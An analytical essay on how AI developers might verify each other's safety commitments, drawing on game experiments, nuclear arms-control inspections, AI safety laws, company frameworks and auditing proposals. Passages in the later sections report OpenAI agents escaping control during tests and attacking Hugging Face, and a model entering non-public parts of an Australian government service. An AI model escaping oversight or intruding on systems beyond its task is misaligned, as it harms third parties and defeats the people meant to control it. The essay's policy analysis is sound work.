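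The evidence is mixed on whether a player's attitude to risk affects their choices. A pilot study in *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game* (Kos, 2012) found that none of the usual measures of risk attitude explained what players did in the first round. But *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* reports that risk-averse people made the risky choice less often, and that being responsible for another player's earnings seemed to strengthen this tendency. *Coordination with indirect messages in the stag-hunt game* (Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which people who avoided ordinary gambles also avoided depending on other people's choices.

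Researchers can separate trust from a taste for gambling by comparing a game with a lottery that has the same possible payoffs. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues developed a method for measuring how much certain money a person would accept in place of each. Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels (2016), in *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game*, found that people took more risk when the uncertainty came from another person than when it came from a lottery. They suggest that a game with aligned interests puts people in a trusting frame of mind. AI rivals who see each other mainly as competitors might not respond the same way.

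### A danger point that nobody can locate

Players in these games know what they must do to succeed, but AI developers don't know how much caution is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in climate policy, where countries may not know how much warming would be catastrophic. Their *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that groups almost always avoid a catastrophe when they know where the danger point is, even if they don't know how bad crossing it would be, but that cooperation collapses when they don't know where it is.

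Suppose, for example, that ten countries each spend 10 on safety, and that a disaster will cost each of them 20 if their total spending falls below 100. A country that spends 1 less saves 1 but loses 20, so it has no reason to cut. If the loss is instead equally likely to be 10 or 30, the average is still 20, and the country still has no reason to cut.

Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. The countries can guarantee safety by spending 15 each, which is still cheaper than a disaster. But a country that then spends 1 less saves 1 and raises the chance of a disaster by only one percentage point, which costs it 0.2 on average. Every country therefore has a reason to cut its spending, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

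In this example, the change happens when the range of possible totals becomes wider than 20. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found that behavior changed sharply around it. Research that sufficiently narrowed the range of possible danger points for AI could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if the danger itself stayed the same.

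*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when players knew the total contribution required, and that groups did worst when players knew neither the total nor how likely each possible total was. AI developers are closer to the second situation, because they disagree about the odds as well as the danger point. In the experiment, early signals that players were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly helped groups coordinate.

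Uncertainty about the danger point also makes pledges less reliable. In threshold experiments of this kind, groups that know the danger point mostly do what they pledge, while groups that don't know it pledge less than they propose and then contribute less than they pledge. AI companies can agree on a precise limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power, and inspectors can check whether they stay within it. But a company that doubts that the danger begins exactly at the limit will still be tempted to go slightly over it, so there needs to be a penalty for exceeding it.

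### From students to companies and states

Experiments are better at showing the effect of changing one condition than at predicting how often people will cooperate. In Deutchman's game with no required number, 50% of players contributed in the first experiment and 66% in the second, although the rules were the same. The 85% in the butcher and baker game therefore does not predict how many companies would comply after a public inspection. The finding that public information often helps is more likely to hold for companies.

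Higher stakes could change behavior in either direction. A chief executive has more reason than a student to work out what rivals will do, and more to lose by trusting them. Executives and heads of government also decide on behalf of other people, which may make the cautious among them more reluctant to rely on a rival. But they also have reputations to protect, and Charness notes that this could make coordination easier outside the laboratory, where people often meet the same partners again.

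The experimenter also gives players credible information, which companies and states have to produce for themselves. Players generally believe what they hear over the loudspeaker, and in most repeated games they learn after each round how the others' choices affected them. Rival states don't have an announcer they all trust, and a violation can stay hidden for years. The experiments show how people respond to such information, but not how rivals can produce it.

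## What arms control inspections showed

The United States and the Soviet Union had no third party that both trusted to announce whether each was complying, and each expected the other to cheat if it could. They still found ways to show each other that they were keeping to limits on nuclear weapons. But Americans first had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate, and they never fully agreed.

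### How much cheating could go unseen

The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces without inspections. Each side relied on its own spy satellites, officially called "national technical means", as Krepon explains in *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected this arrangement by barring both countries from interfering with each other's satellites or defeating them by deliberate concealment.

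Jimmy Carter's administration, which signed SALT II in 1979, called the treaty's verification "adequate". In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing, Milburn and Watman (1979) defined verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. Verification could therefore be adequate even if it missed a trivial breach, but not if it missed a secret deployment large enough to matter in a war.

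They thought such a deployment would be very hard to hide. A new weapon had to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, which took at least ten years, and the United States could watch every stage except research. Even if it had only a 50% chance of noticing each of the other four stages, it would miss all four just 6% of the time. This figure assumes that the chances are independent. If one deception covered all four stages, such as passing off a new missile as a permitted one, the chance of missing it would be closer to 50%. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critic of the treaty accused the administration of ignoring Soviet deception and the problems of defining a violation and enforcing compliance.

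According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, Ronald Reagan's administration replaced the test of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which meant more on-site inspection. Yet the written definitions of the two standards look similar. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Like the "adequate" standard, this one allows small violations to go undetected and depends on how much time there is to respond.

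The underlying disagreement was over which violations were significant. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, pointed out that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with SALT, and that the Reagan administration rejected SALT on the same evidence. Krass thought that arguments about verification often stood in for arguments about military doctrine. Better satellite photographs would not have settled those arguments. Someone who believes that a few dozen extra missiles would change nothing can accept the photographs, but someone who believes that they could decide a crisis will want inspectors at the factory.

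### Why more access can make agreement harder

The stricter side could have demanded more access, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most arms control fails at this point, because the access that proves a state's compliance can also show an enemy how to defeat it. In their model, one state watches another that could arm in secret. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep to the deal. The states can make a deal only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

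Suppose that each attempt to arm in secret costs a state 0.1. If the attempt succeeds, the state ends up 3 better off, and if the other side catches it first, 2 worse off. With a 20% chance of success, monitors have to catch at least 31% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded, because

0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.31 × 2 − 0.1 ≈ 0

With a 40% chance of success, they have to catch 92%. If monitoring that caught more than 60% would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, the two states could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. If monitoring revealed only compliance, they could always make a deal, because the suspected state could allow as much monitoring as necessary.

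Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

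Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had concealed the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A party that refuses an inspection may therefore be complying, and the other side may have no safe way to find out.

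### The bargain in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Even one missile would be a violation, which avoided some of the argument over numbers. But satellites that could count fixed silos could easily miss these missiles, which traveled on mobile launchers and could move at night.

The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty came closer, U.S. officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended having no inspections, and the United States dropped its proposal.

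One Soviet factory posed a special difficulty because it made the permitted SS-25 missile, whose first stage was the same as that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. Inspectors could tell whether the missile was an SS-20, and they learned little enough about the SS-25 that the Soviet military could accept the scans.

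Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as support for their theory. The scanner fits the theory well, but the change in Soviet attitudes fits less well. Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so the leaders' view of the risk changed, as well as the risk itself. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to such shifts. According to New Books Network's summary, the uncertainty that follows a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

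### How each side learned what the other knew

The INF Treaty was the first to let American and Soviet inspectors work on each other's soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The Arms Control Association's *Can the INF Treaty Survive?* reports that the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Inspectors checked the declared sites at the start and watched the destruction. They could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a quota that fell to 10 by the end. Each side also kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's factories. New START, which took effect in 2011, used similar methods to verify limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers for each country.

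The process began with an exchange of data. Under New START, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers every six months. To keep the lists current, they notified each other whenever a weapon moved or changed status, and exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications. Each country therefore knew which claims the other would check.

Inspectors then checked the claims, up to 18 times a year on each side and 328 times in all. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Both sides signed a report and kept a copy, so each knew the result and had evidence that the other knew it too. If a spy had counted the same warheads, the United States would have known that Russia was complying, but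 Russia wouldn't have known that the United States knew.

These spot checks roughly met the American standard of "effective" verification, because they were likely to find a large violation within a year or so, though they would probably miss a small one. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles and couldn't remove them before inspectors arrived. Ten checks of randomly chosen missiles would catch it 89% of the time. If it cheated on only one missile in a hundred, ten checks would catch it about 10% of the time.

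Either side could raise a compliance concern in a standing commission, which was the Special Verification Commission under INF and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START. The suspected country learned there what its rival had noticed and could explain it before the suspicion spread. But each government still decided for itself whether the other was complying. Woolf describes this judgment as essentially political, because the evidence is rarely complete and the treaty's wording may not settle the case.

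### How the inspections ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials began raising concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly declared a violation the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that Russia kept denying that it had violated the treaty, even after the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission in 2016 and later supplied the missile's Russian designation. By then both sides knew which missile was in dispute, but inspectors no longer had the right to go and look. The treaty ended in 2019.

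New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. According to NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, Russia promised to stay within the treaty's main limits but stopped inspections, notifications and meetings of the treaty's commission, and the United States responded with countermeasures. Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, but it doesn't explain why Russia also stopped attending meetings, which would have exposed very little.

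The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but the United States didn't reply. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Russia says it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does. The last totals the two countries exchanged date from September 2022, when the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. There are now no binding limits and no inspections. In Shenzhen on November 19, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

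Lewis suggests that all three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which satellites can count. Outsiders can't be sure how many of China's silos contain missiles, so its total could be about 492 or as high as 642. Either figure is below 700, so nobody would have to look inside the silos for now. However, such a high limit would let China keep adding missiles and bombers for some time, and the pledge would not cover warheads.

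### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil never built nuclear weapons, but by the late 1980s both could enrich uranium, and each had reason to wonder what the other intended. Their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985 and later visited each other's secretly built enrichment plants. The countries began inspecting each other after a joint declaration in November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

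According to ABACC, Brazilian inspectors examine Argentina's facilities and Argentine inspectors examine Brazil's. They collect equipment and seals from ABACC, visit the plant with its operator present, and file their findings in a shared database. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also takes part. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, who carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities.

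Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, which gives both countries a reason to trust the results. An Argentine inspector has little motive to overlook a Brazilian violation. She is also unlikely to harass her hosts, because she knows that Brazilians will soon be inspecting plants in her own country. The IAEA's presence reassures outsiders, who might otherwise suspect the two countries of covering for each other.

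The neighbors also had less to fear from openness than the superpowers, because neither was planning to attack the other. Still, in 2004 Brazil insisted on shielding the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant from view, and the IAEA eventually accepted arrangements that let it account for the uranium without seeing the machines in full.

Valente's *ARGENTINA-BRAZIL* (2010) reports that an official of ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, recommended its model of joint inspections to India and Pakistan and to the two Koreas. Those countries keep forces ready to fight each other, so inspections would expose much more than they did in Argentina and Brazil. Argentina and Brazil had also reconciled politically before inspections began. ABACC is therefore better evidence that joint inspections can preserve trust than that they can create it.

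### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected a violation could consult the suspect or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. For the same reason, an undetected Soviet violation seemed tolerable to them.

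The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

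The convention gave the Soviets no assurance either. Some veterans of the Soviet program later said they had believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its weapons, but it had no agreed way to show this. Proof might not have stopped the Soviet program, since some of its leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway.

Coe and Vaynman predict that restraint will fail when satellites can't verify compliance and inspections would expose too much. Biology fits this description, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. After the Cold War, the United States opposed routine inspections, largely to protect its biodefense work. The theory explains less well why states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. They probably gave up little by signing a ban that nobody could enforce.

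### What AI rivals could borrow

AI has few objects as easy to count as missile silos. Engineers are studying ways to inspect the nearest equivalents, advanced chips and large data centers. But counting chips doesn't show whether a company ran a safety test or what it is training. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is harder to control if its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart, and if it is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both properties, so in this respect it is closer to biology than to missiles.

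AI rivals may also have much less time to respond. Milburn and Watman assumed at least ten years between the start of a weapons program and its deployment. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the time to respond starts at 12 months and shrinks. Monitoring must also be much closer when a secret effort is likely to succeed quickly, as in the numerical example for Coe and Vaynman's theory.

Mutual inspection also gets harder as the number of parties grows. The United States and Russia could each inspect the other and decide for themselves how to respond. Six AI companies inspecting one another would need 15 such pairings, and each would open its laboratories to five competitors. Companies mainly risk losing trade secrets or having a model stolen, while governments also risk inspectors learning how to sabotage a data center.

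Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether each side is complying. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but the parties have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep everything else secret. After what happened in Iraq, a Chinese developer might reasonably worry that other people would read an American auditor's notes.

The procedures that revealed a single fact, such as the X-ray scanner and the covered warheads, are easier to adapt to AI. An auditor might similarly confirm that a company ran a named test on a particular model, without taking away the model or the company's methods. The company and its rivals could then sign the same record of the result.

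AI developers would also have to decide how large a violation they could tolerate missing, the question that divided Americans over SALT. If the agreement limits the pace of development, a company that goes slightly over the limit may gain little, and spot checks that usually catch large violations could be enough. Those checks would not be enough if a single secretly trained model could cause a catastrophe by itself, because they would probably miss that model.

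## What AI companies disclose and whether they keep their pledges

Under New START, each country gave an account of its own weapons, which inspectors from the other country then checked. AI companies also publish accounts of how they test and protect their models, but usually nobody with access to the company checks them. Because every rival can read a published document and knows that the others can, it becomes common knowledge, or nearly so, that the company has issued the document and what it contains, but not that it is true.

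A published claim of compliance can still be evidence if racing companies are less likely to make it than complying ones. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.4 probability that B is complying, and B publishes a statement that it is, as any complying company would. If every racing company would publish the same statement, A learns nothing, as in Aumann's argument about promises. But if the law punishes false statements, and this deters a third of racing companies from making one, A's estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3), or 0.5, which is just enough for A to comply when L = 20.

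### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report on each new model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that these developers must update the framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

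New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Both states now impose their heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires yearly independent audits.

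In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they meet this duty by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

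| | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
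| European Union | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the Californian and European rules are in force in December 2026. The dates and fines for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This provision could make published claims worth believing, but the fine is small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A Californian fine would probably deter such a company mainly through the embarrassment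 and lawsuits that might follow.

### What level of risk companies say they accept

None of these laws sets a limit on risk that applies to every company. California requires each developer to describe its own thresholds and follow its own framework. The European code goes further by requiring signatories to stop if they judge a systemic risk unacceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Two companies can therefore comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

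METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks and separates the conditions for halting deployment from those for halting development. The difference matters because a company that only delays a release can keep developing more capable models internally. The versions that five developers published in 2025 varied widely on both sets of conditions.

| Company | Example of a trigger | What the company undertook to do |
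|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Have sufficient safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI | "Critical": the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat | Halt development until it has specified sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Strengthen security and safeguards, and pause training of more capable models if the security isn't ready |
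| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level", such as giving major help with a mass-casualty attack | Release it only if a company body approves the case that it is safe |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent | Stop development |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted requests in a test | Withhold the model |

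None of the five companies stated a probability of catastrophe that it would accept. The numbers in xAI's framework are the easiest to check, but they measure how often a model refuses. A model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests could still answer a persistent user. OpenAI's framework addressed harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far above California's threshold for catastrophic risk. An outsider who knew that both OpenAI and Meta were following their frameworks could not tell which was being more careful.

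Some of the triggers depended on what rivals did. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" has a similar effect, because a model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe once a competitor's model can do the same.

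Developers in an assurance game would be expected to set these conditions, and rivals benefit from knowing about them. The conditions also mean that a single careless release could lead several developers to loosen their frameworks one after another, much as one defection unravels cooperation among the five companies in the example based on Granovetter's thresholds.

Companies can also rewrite the frameworks. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. SB 53 allows such changes but requires a large developer to publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Rivals will therefore learn that a company has dropped a promise, but perhaps only after it has begun to act on the change. A safety agreement between companies would need to require notice before the change.

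Vague wording can have the same effect as a rewrite. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which in its view this one couldn't. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Both sides could read the framework and knew that OpenAI had released the model, but they still disagreed about whether it had complied.

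### How companies kept earlier pledges

Before the laws, governments relied on voluntary pledges. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76% of cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

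The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A score of zero on an indicator meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a low score may have kept its pledges without showing it publicly. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. The study is therefore a poor measure of compliance but a good measure of what a rival could have learned about it from public sources. On average, a rival would have found too little evidence on nearly half of the indicators.

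Companies also published selectively. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a program to detect threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence of testing for every kind of danger named in the pledge. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, and the average score for that commitment was 17%. Some of this silence is reasonable, since details of a company's defenses could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

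The high scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

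At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. They said they would publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, and by the end of 2025 METR had found published frameworks from twelve. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored those twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best part of every framework would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified what would make them pause development.

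This second study graded the quality of the promises, while the first looked for evidence that companies had kept them. A company could score well on both and still neglect safety in ways outsiders can't see. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, combines both kinds of evidence in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, its panel of experts gave no company higher than a C+ overall or higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over AI. These grades reflect the panel's view of how much risk is acceptable, so a company that disagrees with that view has little reason to accept them.

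### When something goes wrong

A rival can learn more from an incident than from a company's framework, because an incident shows how the company's safeguards performed. But the company usually finds out first and decides how much to tell. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests more than 80 times, by the company's own admission to investigators, and that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. If that is right, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements knew of at most a third of the incidents. No court has tested the claim yet, and the public count may have left out minor cases.

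Even a fully honest company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI apparently did not notice its own loss of control. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

A simple count of reported incidents is misleading because it also depends on how many incidents a company notices and chooses to report. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year, notices nine and reports all nine. Another has forty, notices ten and reports five. The second company looks safer, although it has four times as many incidents and watches its models less closely. If rivals or customers punish the company that reports more incidents, they give every company a reason to stop looking for them.

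The legal definition of an incident also leaves gaps. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report a similar attack may depend on whether the agents' conduct counts as deception and how much danger it reveals.

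Rival companies see even less than the state does, because incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must instead send the legislature an anonymized yearly summary, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date. If the summary mentions one grave incident among six companies, the five that had none won't know which of their rivals had it. They also won't know whether any company broke a promise, since an accident can happen to a company that keeps all its commitments.

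A company may report its failures more candidly to a regulator that keeps them confidential, but confidential reports do little to assure other companies that it is complying. The regulator could publish a short finding on whether each company reported its failures on time and corrected them, while keeping the technical details secret.

### Disclosure as a first step

The main argument for disclosure is that publishing a framework gives away few secrets and creates something to enforce. The company's statements can later be compared with what investigators or employees find. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which matters because they can see both the published promise and what the company does. An employee who knows that her company skipped a test can do much more with that knowledge if the company has publicly claimed to have run it.

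The suit against OpenAI shows that a state can challenge a company's public statements about safety even without a special disclosure law. Its caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and one of its main allegations is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would be trivial if a court counted each misleading statement once, but could be very large if it counted each user who was misled. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. Checking a public statement after the fact can therefore be slow, and a rival would have to decide whether to keep complying long before a verdict.

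A second difficulty is that punishing false statements gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. A lawyer would rather defend "we conduct appropriate testing" than "we ran these six tests on this model before release". Rules can help by specifying what companies must disclose and requiring precise terms. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Disclosure can also do harm if it covers the wrong things, such as test scores that show how close competing companies are to each other.

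Disclosure is most useful for facts that a company would find hard to fake or embarrassing to withdraw, such as the date of a test, the name of the tester or the text of a threshold. It is least useful for revealing what a company is training in secret, which is the fact that matters most in a pact to limit the pace of development. The Illinois law addresses this weakness by having auditors check whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York removed a similar clause after heavy industry lobbying.

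### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

No Californian or European regulator can compel a Chinese laboratory to tell the American government about an accident in China. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for sharing news of such accidents. The American side proposed it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

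The United States and China announced the channel in slightly different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing, but neither government has published a definition that would confirm this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either country should do after an alert.

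Without a threshold for reporting incidents, the other country can learn very little from silence on the line. It could mean that nothing happened, nobody noticed, or officials decided the incident wasn't serious enough. An alert would be more informative, because a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident. But it would still be the government's own account, and it might leave out how capable the model was.

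The hotline could be more useful for preventing false alarms. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, summarized by EconoTimes, and argues that the United States and China need shared criteria for when to call and how to respond.

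The earlier monitoring example shows how much a working hotline might help. With L = 10 and a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation starts a race, an agreement was stable only if monitors caught at least 40% of cheats. If prompt explanations halved that chance, the value of joint compliance would rise from 4.4 to 4.7, and monitors would need to catch only about 33%. But the explanations would have to be believable, and a cheating country would also call its violation an accident.

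## Joint audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company that explains its own accident or reports that it ran a safety test is asking its rivals to take its word. An audit gives them a better basis for judging the claim, because someone other than the company has examined the evidence.

How thorough the audit has to be depends on who relies on it. A party that worries less about a catastrophe has a higher assurance threshold, so it needs an auditor who is harder to fool.

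### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) argue that AI companies can't create well-founded trust just by publishing information, because they have good reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise. They propose that independent auditors check the companies' claims about safety and security, and compare what the companies do with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they have some stake in the proposal.

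Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, since a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. They would need access to the models' internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions, and they would interview staff. The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can offer | Status |
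|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller examination that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
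| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

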